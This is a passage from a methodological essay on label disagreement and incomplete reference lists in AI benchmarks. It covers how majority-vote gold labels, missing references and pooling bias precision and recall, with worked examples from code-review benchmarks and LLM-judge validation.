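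log-odds that judge k accepts annotator i's label for item j = constant + annotator_i + judge_k + item_j + pair_ik.

If each item has one correct answer and some items are hard, most of the variation in whether judges accept annotators' reasons should come from the items. If the correct answer differs from person to person, most of it should come from the annotators and the annotator-judge pairs, because like-minded people would consistently accept each other's reasons. In VariErr, the variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for annotator-judge pairs and 0.02 for annotators.

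Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better. Their rule supports this less clearly than they suggest, because it requires annotator and pair variances far above the item variance, and here both are far below it. The largest variance, for judges, shows that some people accept reasons more readily than others, but this could be mere strictness, the model's ρ. The pair variance is better evidence, but it is only a tenth of the total, and the 16 pairs include each annotator judging their own work. Chew and colleagues also concede that shared training or a shared rule of thumb could produce matching pairs. The data look mixed, with some items that are hard for everyone and some lasting differences between people.

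In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) confirm that the four annotators had lasting habits. A classifier that guessed who had written a label and its reason was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% from an average of fifty, compared with 25% by chance. But these habits include writing style, so an annotator can be recognisable without holding a different view of what is true.

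### The argument for human label variation

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term human label variation for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all hold. The case against a single gold label has three premises:

1. Competent annotators who do their best give the same item different labels.
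2. They still differ after reflection.
3. If competent people still differ after reflection, no single label is correct.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked medical experts and crowd workers which relation a sentence expresses between two medical terms. The experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. One sentence says that patients who received gadolinium agents show signs of a disease. Annotators disagreed over whether this expresses "cause" or "side effect", and both readings are reasonable.

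*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GoEmotions, a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments, all the annotators of a comment chose the same emotion only 13.6% of the time. Individual indecision isn't the main cause of such differences. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of their responses.

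These rates still overstate legitimate variation. Some of the 28 categories in GoEmotions are similar, such as annoyance and disapproval. Competent people also make mistakes. Aroyo and Welty's experts marked a sentence as stating a causal link between haemophilia and a joint disease because they knew the link existed, although the sentence didn't state it.

The evidence for the second premise is more mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two model responses were. Their agreement on similarity of meaning was low (alpha = 0.33), but when they rated a pair again after a delay, no rater's score changed by more than one point on the five-point scale. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had six annotators repeat some of their work after five months. Their new scores had a rank correlation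 of 0.788 with their old ones, higher than the correlation between different annotators.

By contrast, *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found that much of the disagreement between its annotators did not last. At first, no two annotators' scores had a correlation above 0.24. When two of them scored the same 250 texts again, the correlation between them was 0.678, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). Some of these texts had started with gaps of more than 50 points, and gaps that extreme tend to shrink on a second attempt anyway, but the first scores were still not settled personal views.

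Repeating a task is also not quite the same as reflecting on it. VariErr comes closer because its annotators read each other's reasons, but they never discussed any items together.

The third premise is the weakest. People can keep disagreeing about a fact because none of them has the evidence. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms edible or poisonous based on a field guide. Mushrooms of unknown edibility were labelled poisonous, and no record survives of which ones they were. Whether such a mushroom makes people ill doesn't depend on the guide or on a vote.

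Högberg and colleagues use the case to argue that every ground truth is a human construction. The labels are constructed, since somebody chose two classes instead of three, but that doesn't make edibility a construction. Another of their examples relies on this difference between a label and the fact it records. In a catalogue of Mars craters, a crater counted as fresh only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it, so, as they say, some fresh craters were probably labelled incorrectly.

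Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative". The case for human label variation doesn't need this claim. Plank accepts a single truth for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. The mushrooms suggest that it is better to divide questions by whether they leave a standard open than by whether people agree. "Does this belong in the report?" leaves the standard open because it doesn't name a reader or a purpose. If the maintainers keep disagreeing about "Can two of the nine payment requests go through?", which leaves no standard open, the right label is "unknown" until someone checks the payment records.

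### Finding the cause

A benchmark author who has a 6-to-4 vote can start by asking the same people again after a few weeks, with the items in a different order. If different people vote "leave out" the second time, the original four votes were mostly noise. If the same four people vote that way again, the cause is stable, but it could still be a misunderstanding, because someone who misread the instructions the first time will probably misread them again. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) adds that retests take time and money and can make annotators careless or lower their standards as they tire. Retesting a sample of the disputed items is usually enough.

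Labels with reasons are more informative than labels alone because the reasons can show whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or a legitimate difference. If a controller writes "the agent only loads the latest order", anyone can check the logs and correct the mistake. A reason such as "true, but costs aren't my job" reflects the controller's view of their role, so there is nothing to correct. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline each label is based on, which would show whether two people applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

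Annotators' reasons can also show that both readings are coherent. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator links it to universalism, because more people get an equal chance. Another links it to achievement and personal security, because such a system may solve problems better.

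People who give the same label may also have different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found this in about 13% of its data. Two annotators might both vote to report the cost finding, one because of the bill and the other because the agent reads more personal data than it needs. They would disagree if the order history became cheap to load.

Naming a single intended reader sharpens a definition and also helps test why annotators disagreed. The author can ask the controllers to vote again, this time on what the maintainer would want. If they now vote "report", the original split was about purpose. If they still vote "leave out", they may be wrong about what the maintainer wants, and the author can ask the maintainer. Because this test changes the question, it explains the first vote but doesn't show that either side answered the original question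 wrongly.

### One standard or many views

Better instructions often remove most disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
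| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The first kind of instruction is *descriptive*, meant to elicit each annotator's own view, and the last is *prescriptive*, meant to have everyone apply one standard. The short definition was also meant to impose a standard, but it made no difference, and Röttger and colleagues think the annotators who received it fell back on their own opinions. A benchmark that defines "valuable" in a single sentence may well have the same problem.

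The detailed guidelines asked annotators to apply a rule instead of reporting whether they felt a text was hateful, and didn't change anyone's mind about what is hateful. Aroyo and Welty say that such guidelines artificially raise agreement scores. They cite a rule under which the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" places Lewinsky in the capital, although one clear reading is that she had left.

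Their general claim that precise guidelines don't improve quality goes too far, though. A company that wants moderators to enforce its policy needs labels that follow the policy, whatever a moderator personally thinks of a post.

Experts can help when annotators disagree about something that can be checked, such as whether a log shows a timeout. They can't always settle what the instructions leave open, because the medical experts above often disagreed with each other, and for some questions it isn't clear who the expert is. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania et al., 2026) describes a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable people in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. The study's researchers concluded that the students had underestimated aggression, while Munir and colleagues trace the community members' labels to a wish to protect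 their neighbourhoods. A third person with the final say would be choosing between the two groups' outlooks.

Munir and colleagues also report that crowd workers avoid dissent because clients may refuse to pay for labels that deviate from the instructions, so some of the consensus in such data comes from the risk of not being paid.

Prescriptive instructions suit a benchmark when someone has the authority to set the standard and users can read it. The shop could decide that a report must include any finding that costs more than €500 a month. If annotators then disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and both can be fixed. The score measures how well a system meets this shop's standard, so it may be of little use to another shop.

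Descriptive instructions suit a benchmark that measures what a group of people think, such as which of two reports engineers prefer. The benchmark's author then has to define the group and recruit enough of its members. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing the group's views takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Low agreement is no longer a sign of poor work in this setting, which makes careless work harder to spot. Aroyo and Welty flag workers who consistently differ from the crowd and don't agree with any other worker. They report that their measures identify poor workers with over 90% effectiveness, but a competent person with a rare view would look much the same on those measures.

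A benchmark can use both kinds of instruction for different questions, such as a strict rule for whether a finding is true and an open question for whether it is useful. The worst choice is not to tell annotators which kind applies, because some will then apply what they take to be the rule while others give their opinion, and the labels won't measure either.

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, chose how to score models based on how much annotators agreed. Annotators answered five questions about 300 TikTok posts. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.81 for whether a post was political and 0.48 for whether it was intolerant. Where alpha was at least 0.667, the researchers scored models against the majority label. Where it was lower, they compared the share of yes answers across a model's repeated runs with the share among annotators.

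The large and medium Gemma 3 models performed the same on political content, but the medium model matched the split among human annotators much more closely on intolerance, with an error of 0.17 against 0.31. The method's weakness is that careless annotation also pushes alpha below the cutoff, and a model then scores well for reproducing annotators' mistakes.

### What a 6-to-4 vote loses

A majority vote labels the cost finding "report", as if all ten people had wanted it, so a system that leaves it out loses as much credit as one that leaves out a finding with unanimous support. If every finding in a benchmark had split 6 to 4, a system that always gave the majority answer would score 100% but match the average annotator only 60% of the time. Two annotators picked at random would agree 47% of the time, because 21 of the 45 possible pairs would agree on each finding.

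The label also doesn't show who was outvoted. Suppose the six in the majority were maintainers and the other four were controllers. A panel of four maintainers and six controllers would have produced "leave out" without anyone changing their mind. If the controllers are outvoted on every finding about costs, a system can earn full marks on those findings with a report that the controllers consider clutter.

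Even when panels are drawn from the same population, a narrow majority can change from one panel to the next. If 60% of all potential annotators would vote "report", a new panel of ten has a 63% chance of a majority for "report", a 20% chance of a tie, and a 17% chance of a majority against it. Aroyo and Welty found that they needed at least 15 workers per sentence for the distribution of answers to stabilize, though they expect the number to vary by task.

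Majority voting works much better on mistakes. In the first version of the worked example, "report" was the one true label and annotators had a 69% chance of giving it. If ten annotators erred independently, they would produce a correct majority 83% of the time and a wrong one about 6% of the time. If a team has to make a single decision and everyone's wishes count equally, the majority's answer also satisfies the most people.

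So whether the four lost votes matter depends on why those people voted as they did, and an author who kept only the label "report" can no longer ask them.

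## Why lists of reference answers are incomplete

The annotators who read the refund agent's 200 logs listed the findings they noticed. Other annotators, or the same people with another week, would have written a somewhat different list. So it makes sense to treat a reference list as a sample from a larger set of valid findings, whose size nobody knows. *Coverage* is the share of that set in the list.

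The size of the set depends on two choices. One is how finely to divide the findings, since "the agent resends requests too often" could count once, or once for every kind of request. The other is how minor a finding can be and still count. Without a lower limit, the set has no clear end, because a reader can keep finding clumsy sentences in the agent's replies. Coverage has a definite value only after the benchmark's author has made both choices. Supposing for now that everyone agrees on which findings are valid also keeps subjectivity out of the calculation.

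### What missing references do to a score

Say there are N valid findings, and the references contain a share c of them. A system lists n findings, of which v are valid, so its true precision is v/n and its true recall is v/N. If the references are a random sample, every valid finding has the same chance c of being on the list, whether or not the system reports it. On average, c × v of the system's findings then match a reference, and there are c × N references in total:

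measured precision = (c × v) / n = c × true precision

measured recall = (c × v) / (c × N) = v / N = true recall.

Gaps in the reference list reduce the number of matches, which is the numerator of both precision and recall. Recall is unchanged because its denominator, the number of findings on the list, shrinks in the same proportion. Precision falls because its denominator, the number of findings the system listed, stays the same.

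Suppose the refund logs support 40 valid findings and the annotators listed 16 of them, a coverage of 0.40. If a system lists 20 findings, of which 16 are valid, the expected number of matches with the annotators' list is 0.40 × 16 = 6.4.

| | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 16/20 = 0.80 | 6.4/20 = 0.32 |
| Recall | 16/40 = 0.40 | 6.4/16 = 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

A reader who took the measured precision to be the share of correct findings would conclude that two-thirds of the findings were wrong, although four-fifths were right. Even a system that made no mistakes would have an average measured precision of only 0.40.

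Measured recall is correct only on average over all the lists the annotators might have written. With a single list of 16 answers, the number of matches typically varies by about plus or minus 1.5, so measured recall would usually fall between 0.30 and 0.50. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of this variation. Adding tasks doesn't make precision more accurate, because its error is in the same direction on every task.

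### Annotators notice the obvious findings first

The errors in recall cancel only if the annotators are no more likely to list what the system finds than what it misses. In practice, people write down what is easy to see. Let s be the share of the system's valid findings that are on the reference list. The formulas then become

measured precision = s × true precision

measured recall = (s / c) × true recall.

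Measured recall is too high if the references include a larger share of the system's valid findings than of all valid findings, and too low if they include a smaller share.

Suppose 20 of the 40 valid findings about the refund agent are obvious and 20 are obscure, and the annotators listed 14 of the obvious ones and 2 of the obscure ones. An obvious finding then has a 70% chance of being on the list, and an obscure one has a 10% chance. Systems X and Y each report 20 findings, of which 16 are valid, but X mostly finds obvious problems and Y mostly finds obscure ones.

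| | Valid findings | Expected matches | Measured precision (true: 0.80) | Measured recall (true: 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 14 obvious, 2 obscure | 10 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| System Y | 2 obvious, 14 obscure | 2.8 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

X scores far higher than Y on the benchmark, although both systems found the same number of valid problems. The team might well prefer Y's report, since its members would probably have noticed the obvious problems that X found without help.

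Peer review offers some evidence that people's attention clusters in this way. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sorted reviewers' comments on 3,900 machine learning papers into 23 subcategories, such as experiments, writing and comparisons with other methods. Every paper had at least three reviewers. On average, one reviewer covered 5.10 subcategories, and all the reviewers of a paper together covered 9.23. Three people who each picked 5.10 subcategories at random would cover about 12 between them, so reviewers' topics overlap more than chance would predict.

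Neither figure is coverage in the sense used above, because a paper may not warrant comments in most of the 23 subcategories. If its experiments are clearly its weak point, every competent reviewer will mention them, which also explains some of the overlap. Comparing the two figures is more informative, because it shows that a single reviewer left out nearly half of the subcategories that the paper's reviewers together commented on. Deng and colleagues also found that AI reviewers' comments received systematically lower scores in subcategories that the human reviewers had left out, which is what happened to system Y.

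AI reviewers also tend to flag the same problems repeatedly. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a test in which a model read the same code up to eight times. The model flagged 10.7% of 110 defective pieces of code in an average reading, and 30.0% at least once in eight readings. If the readings had been independent and every defect equally likely to be caught, the total would have been about 60%, so the model evidently kept flagging much the same code. If annotators and systems also find the *same* problems easy, s is larger than c and measured recall is too high.

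The way the list is built can skew it further. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* cut 1,313 human comments to 234, keeping only those that could be turned into a working test and that a coding agent could resolve. This makes scoring more reliable, but a system gets little credit for spotting problems that are hard to test.

### "Representative" is a claim that needs evidence

Some papers describe their references as incomplete but representative. *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 insights about 100 data tables, calls its annotations "representative rather than exhaustive". In the terms used above, a list is representative if s equals c for every system that the benchmark scores. Nobody can tell from the list alone whether this is true.

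Zhu and colleagues checked whether the references were correct, logical, consistent with one another and free of repetition. A list of only obvious insights could pass all four checks. There is also reason to doubt that the references work like a random sample, because a language model drafted questions about each table, wrote code to answer them and turned the answers into insights, which people then checked. Agent Poirot, the framework that scored highest with an LLM judge, works in much the same way. Some of its lead may come from asking the kind of question that produced the references.

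One way to test whether the list is representative is to have a second group of annotators write their own list without seeing the first, then score several systems against both. If the systems' recall is similar on the two lists, the first list is at least representative of what such annotators notice, though both groups may miss the same things. A stronger test is to have annotators judge which of a sample of each system's unmatched findings are valid, then use their answers to estimate s, the share of that system's valid findings that the list contains. If s is 60% for one system and 15% for another, the list isn't representative.

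*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* had a model write its references by comparing each piece of code with a better version. To test this procedure, the paper applied it to 100 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) and recovered about 81% of the 126 comments that human reviewers had made. This is good evidence that such references include most of what human reviewers raise, but the test can't measure how well they cover problems the reviewers missed.

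### CodeReviewBench

*CodeReviewBench* looked in detail at what one reference list left out. Most of its authors work at Martian, which funded the study and maintains the benchmark. One works at Greptile and another at Augment, which both develop code-review tools that the benchmark evaluates. The reference list also builds on data that these two companies had released, although the authors say they audited and revised it first. They also remark that every vendor that publishes a benchmark of this kind wins it.

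The list contains 136 issues in 50 pull requests. Greptile compiled the first version, Augment refined it, and the Martian team removed an incorrect issue and added severity labels. Each time someone independently reviewed the same pull requests, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign that the process was converging. This would be expected if the list has no firm lower limit on how minor an issue can be, and the authors say that the boundary between actionable issues and quibbles about style still needs to be clearer.

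To look for gaps in the list, the team collected the unmatched comments from 20 review tools and grouped those with similar wording. In 41 groups, tools from at least three independent families had flagged the same issue. Many of the largest groups described real bugs. Ten tools flagged an off-by-one error in a stylesheet, six flagged code that could crash when a value was missing, and five flagged a security flaw that would let an attacker inject code into a web page. Other groups contained legitimate but minor points that the annotators may have left out on purpose.

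The paper calls this evidence suggestive, not conclusive, because tools trained on similar data can make the same mistake. The count could also be too low, since grouping by shared words misses concerns that tools phrase differently, and the threshold of three families excludes any real bug that only one or two families reported. If all 41 concerns and all 136 listed issues are valid, the list covers at most 77% of the real issues (136 of 177).

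The listed issues had problems too. All 20 tools missed six of them, and four of those were minor points of style that, according to the paper, experienced reviewers would usually skip. At least three other issues were wrong or debatable, including an objection to a Python 3.13 feature in a project that targets that version. An issue that doesn't belong on the list is an error or a difference in standards, not a gap, although the paper describes the list as incomplete in both directions. Every tool missing an issue also doesn't count against it, since the issue may just be hard to find.

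The paper concludes that gaps in the reference list make precision too low and recall too high. Its derivation supports the claim about precision. Its argument about recall is that the denominator is too small, but this leaves out the numerator, which is also too small whenever the tool had found the missing issue. Tools had found all 41 of the missing concerns, since that is how the team identified them.

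A tool that caught 64 of the 136 issues has a recall of 0.47, about the median for commercial tools on this list. If the team added all 41 concerns, the list would grow to 177 issues. The tool's recall would fall to 70/177 = 0.40 if it had raised six of the added concerns, and rise to 89/177 = 0.50 if it had raised 25. It would stay about the same if the tool had raised about 19.

Most tools were probably below that point. Each concern came from at least three of the 20 tools, so the average tool raised at least six, but only one of the paper's leading examples was raised by as many as ten tools. So the paper is probably right that recall is too high for a typical tool. This happens because the references cover what the tool found better than what it missed, which may not be true of every tool. Bad references can also make recall too low. Removing the six issues that no tool caught would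 raise this tool's recall from 0.47 to 0.49.

The second half of *CodeReviewBench* replaces the annotators' list with what developers did. An LLM judge extracts the tool's suggestions and the problems the developer fixed afterwards from public pull request records, then matches the two. Precision is the share of suggestions that the developer acted on, and recall is the share of fixed problems that the tool had suggested. *CodeReviewBench* then compares how the two methods rank the 11 tools that appear in both halves.

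| Score | Spearman's rho between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.53 |
| F1 | −0.05 |

With only 11 tools, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 0.12 to 0.94, so the rankings agree on the broad order but may differ on tools ranked next to each other. The agreement on recall could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

The two F1 rankings are unrelated, even though the precision and recall rankings both agree to some extent, because F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. In the developers' data, precision is on average 1.53 times recall, so differences in recall affect F1 most. On the annotators' list the ratio is 0.78, so differences in precision matter more. Tools that comment a lot tend to have higher recall and lower precision, so different tools do well on the two versions of F1. Giving precision more weight in the formula raised the correlation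 to 0.55 and then to 0.66.

Random gaps in a list can reverse the order of two tools' F1 scores. In the developers' data, the tool CodeRabbit has a precision of 0.554 and a recall of 0.499, for an F1 of 0.53. Greptile has 0.728 and 0.374, for an F1 of 0.49. Scoring the same output against a random half of the references would halve both tools' precision and leave their recall unchanged. CodeRabbit's F1 would fall to 0.36 and Greptile's to 0.37. The order of the precisions would not change, since random gaps multiply every tool's precision by the same number.

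The finding that precision carries over better than F1 favors Greptile, which ranks second of 11 on precision in the developers' data and sixth on F1. But the arithmetic gives an independent reason to expect this finding, and the team has published its prompts, code and the annotators' list.

The paper also goes too far in stating that the developers' data do not share the annotators' bias. According to its own limitations section, a problem that both the developer and the tool overlooked is never counted, and a suggestion that the developer valued but postponed counts as wrong. Developers also often fix something because the tool pointed it out, so each tool adds to the list it is scored against, which makes s larger than c and recall too high. More than half of the 518,000 pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review, which could mean that the comments were useless or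 that nobody read them. The default filters exclude these cases and keep about 41% of the data.

### Estimating how much is missing

Two annotators who work independently can give a rough idea of a list's coverage. Suppose annotator A lists 12 findings about the refund agent and annotator B lists 10, and they have four in common. B noticed four of A's 12 findings, or a third. If B notices a third of all valid findings, then B's 10 findings are a third of the total, which is therefore about 30. In general,

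estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked. The annotators' combined list has 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 of an estimated 30 findings, so its estimated coverage is 18/30 = 0.60. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With three shared findings instead of four, the estimated total would be 40, and with five it would be 24.

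The estimate is also usually too low, because the formula assumes that B is no more likely to notice a finding that A noticed than any other finding. Suppose there are 40 valid findings, and each annotator has a 60% chance of noticing each of 10 obvious ones and a 15% chance of noticing each of 30 obscure ones. On average, each lists 10.5 findings and they share about 4.3, much as in the example. The formula gives a total of about 26. The combined list has about 17 findings, so the team would believe it had covered 65% of the total when it had covered 42%.

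Some mistakes make the estimate too high instead. If A reads the first hundred logs and B the second hundred, they will share few findings however careful they are. Invalid findings also raise the estimate, since two people rarely make the same mistake. Overly strict matching raises it too. If two more of A's findings are the same as two of B's in different words, counting them as shared raises the number of shared findings from four to six and lowers the estimated total from 30 to 20.

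The overlap also provides a human baseline. Scored against A's list, B has a precision of 4/10 = 0.40 and a recall of 4/12 = 0.33, even though all of B's findings are valid. A system with the same scores may be doing as well as a competent annotator.

Usability researchers know this problem as the *evaluator effect*. In a usability test, people try out a product while evaluators watch and list the problems they run into. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems. All four evaluators found only 20% of these, and 46% were each found by only one evaluator. That is about 43 problems, or an average of 11 per evaluator, so a fifth evaluator would probably have added several more.

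*The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven usability studies, found that evaluators differed widely in the problems they reported, whether the problems were severe or cosmetic and whether the evaluators were experienced or novices. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports agreement between evaluators of 5% to 65%, depending on the study. The two refund annotators agree on 4 of 18 findings, or 22%, if agreement means the findings both listed as a fraction of those either listed. Evaluators in usability studies probably differ partly because they disagree about what counts as a problem, and not only because they overlook some.

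### What to do with unmatched findings

The simplest remedy is to report only recall, so that unmatched findings don't count as errors. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* does this, partly because the validity of a comment about code can depend on design assumptions. The study tested whether AI reviewers do better when they can see how a coding agent arrived at its code. The best method recovered 30.35% of the 882 references on average, compared with 23.03% for reviewers who saw only the finished change and the surrounding code.

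Long lists of findings can inflate recall. Over all six combinations of coding model and review tool, the best method recovered 34% more references than the basic one while producing only about 2.5% more comments. Longer lists therefore explain little of the gain, though the share of wrong comments could still have changed. Recall alone also doesn't help system Y, because the annotators tended to overlook its findings.

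Deng and colleagues handle incomplete references by scoring an AI reviewer in a subcategory only if human reviewers commented on it. This removes the penalty for raising a topic that no human mentioned. The references can still have gaps within a subcategory, however, since a human reviewer who criticised one experiment may have overlooked a flaw in another. The method also ignores the AI reviewer's comments in subcategories where no human commented, so it neither rewards good comments there nor penalises nonsense.

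Annotators can judge each unmatched finding on its merits, which can greatly change how good a tool appears. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* reports that four AI tools passed only 20% to 32% of the tests built from human comments. But when two annotators examined all 92 comments the tools made on six pull requests, they judged 77 of them (84%) useful. The 92 comments weren't limited to unmatched ones, so 84% isn't the share of unmatched comments that were valid. The standard was also fairly lenient, because any valid issue or suggested improvement counted as useful.

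The paper concludes that the tools clearly lag behind human reviewers, who have a pass rate of 100%. But the tests come from those reviewers' comments, and the team discarded every comment that didn't lead a coding agent to pass its test, so the reviewers were guaranteed to score 100%. A second human reviewer, working independently, would surely have missed many of the same issues.

Adjudication can correct precision but not recall, because valid findings that neither the annotators nor the system noticed remain unknown. It also takes time and must be repeated for each new system, though annotators can reduce the work by judging a random sample. If they accept 70 of 100 randomly chosen unmatched findings, the share of all unmatched findings they would accept is probably between 61% and 79%. Adjudication also brings back subjectivity, which is a harder problem. Agreeing with a plausible sentence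 takes less effort than noticing a problem in 200 logs, so annotators may accept remarks that they would never have thought worth writing down.

Zhu and colleagues used three language models to judge each insight that matched no reference, and counted it as correct if at least two accepted it. Under this rule, the best system's share of correct insights rose to 76.2%. The procedure is practical to repeat for every system, but if two models wrongly accept the same false insight, it counts as correct even when the third rejects it.

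Researchers can also pool the findings of many systems, have people check them, and add the valid ones to the references. Search engine researchers have long built their test collections this way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to code review in *AACR-Bench*. They started with 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests. Eighty software engineers then checked 2,145 comments from six language models, with at least two engineers per comment. This added 1,114 issues, for a total of 1,505. The human reviews had therefore covered at most 26% of the issues on the final list.

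Pooling favours the systems that contribute to the pool. In the first example, the list contained 16 of the 40 valid findings, and the system found 16 valid ones, about 6.4 of which were listed. If the annotators check its output and add the other 9.6, the list grows to 25.6 findings and includes everything valid that the system found. An equally good system outside the pool, whose valid findings are a random selection from the 40, would on average have fewer of them on the list.

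| | Contributed to the pool | Stayed outside | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The contributor's precision is now correct, but its recall is too high because its own findings make up much of the list. The outsider's recall is correct, but its precision is too low. This is why *AACR-Bench* scores should be read with caution, since six models contributed to the pool and the benchmark scores five of them. A model released next year will be in the outsider's position. A fairer way to compare contributors with newcomers is to score each system against the pool without the findings that only that system contributed.

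A pool also covers only the outputs that people have checked. In one set-up that Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 recovered 47% of the references with 7% precision, which implies about 700 matches among roughly 10,000 comments. That is nearly five times as many comments as the engineers had checked from all six models together. Many of the other 9,300 are probably wrong or trivial, but most count as errors without anyone having read them.

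People still need to check machine output when more of it is added to the pool. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the eight readings that raised recall to 30.0% also flagged 16.0% of the code that had nothing wrong with it. Without a human check, such false alarms would enter the reference list, and a system that didn't repeat them would score lower on recall.

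## What automated judges are checked against

Checking findings by hand takes so long that many benchmark authors give most of the work to an LLM judge. First they have to show that the judge grades as people would. Usually, several people rate each item in a sample, the authors reduce those ratings to a majority label, and the judge passes if it matches that label often enough. For the refund agent, five annotators might each mark the same 100 findings "report" or "leave out". If the judge matches the majority on 85 of them, the team lets it grade the next 10,000 findings alone.

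This procedure makes the majority label the ground truth for the judge, so the problems with gold labels apply here too. The judge loses as much credit for agreeing with two annotators against three as for contradicting all five, so the team can't tell from the 85% alone whether the 15 misses are clear errors or reasonable minority views.

### When more than one answer is right

Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 framework distinguishes two reasons an instruction can leave several answers open. An instruction is *ambiguous* if it doesn't give enough information to settle on one meaning, as with the "Cheesehead" sentence, and *vague* if it doesn't indicate where to draw the line, as with "Is this finding valuable?" An item's *valid response set* contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable reading. True performance is the share of answers that fall inside these sets rather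 than the share that match the gold label.

If every gold label is a valid answer, scoring against gold labels can underestimate performance under this definition but cannot overestimate it. In the same paper's simulation, the underestimate grew with the share of items that have several valid answers, as the definition implies.

The framework's more practical idea is to put limits on the judge's true performance. Suppose a random sample suggests that 20 of the 100 findings have more than one valid answer. The judge's 15 misses could all be among those 20 or all be outside them, so its true performance is between 85% and 100%. If the team knows which 20 they are, and nine of the misses are among them, the upper limit falls to 94%. If each finding has only two possible answers, the judge's true performance is exactly 94%, because both answers are valid for those 20.

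The paper suggests sorting items by how much raters agree and treating those below some cutoff as open. Like the cutoff Ruiz and colleagues used, this one can make judges look better when the annotators were careless. The definition is also lenient, since a judge that flipped a coin on the 20 open findings would get full marks for them.

### Forced choice and response sets

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, set a stricter test. Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, in which raters must pick one option even if they find several reasonable. Raters can instead mark every option they consider reasonable, which gives a *response set*. The possible response sets for a yes-or-no question are yes, no, and both. The judge also marks every reasonable option, and a good judge's response sets resemble the human ones.

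Forced choice loses information that nobody can recover from the votes. Say ten annotators have to choose, and four pick "report". Perhaps those four consider only "report" reasonable and the other six consider only "leave out" reasonable. Or perhaps all ten find both answers reasonable and four happened to pick "report". In the first case 40% of the annotators would accept "report", and in the second all of them would. For two options, the model in the paper amounts to

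share choosing "report" = share who accept only "report" + f × share who accept both,

where f is how often people who accept both answers pick "report" when they have to choose. The team observes only the left-hand side, so many combinations on the right fit equally well. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task tells raters what to do when several options are reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option for such cases is enough for a yes-or-no question.

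The missing information matters because people and judges can have different values of f. An unsure annotator may leave a finding out to keep the report short, while a judge includes it to be safe. They disagree under forced choice even though both would have marked the same response set.

The ranking of two judges can reverse, as in this example. Suppose annotators consider four of ten findings clearly worth reporting, three clearly not, and three borderline. When they have to choose, they mark the borderline findings as not worth reporting.

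| | Annotators | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clear "report" findings | Report | Report 3, leave out 1 | Report |
| 3 clear "leave out" findings | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| 3 open findings, forced choice | Leave out | Leave out | Report |
| 3 open findings, response set | Both | Leave out only | Both |
| **Matches, forced choice** | | **9 of 10** | **7 of 10** |
| **Matches, response sets** | | **6 of 10** | **10 of 10** |

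The usual procedure would select Judge P. Suppose the team then uses it as a filter that keeps any finding for which "report" is a reasonable answer. According to the annotators' response sets, the filter should keep seven findings. Judge Q would keep all seven, but Judge P would keep only three. P also makes one clear error, which is hard to detect from its score of nine out of ten.

I made this example as stark as possible. In practice, a swap can happen only if there are enough open items and the judges tend to favor different answers on them than people do.

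### The toxicity experiment

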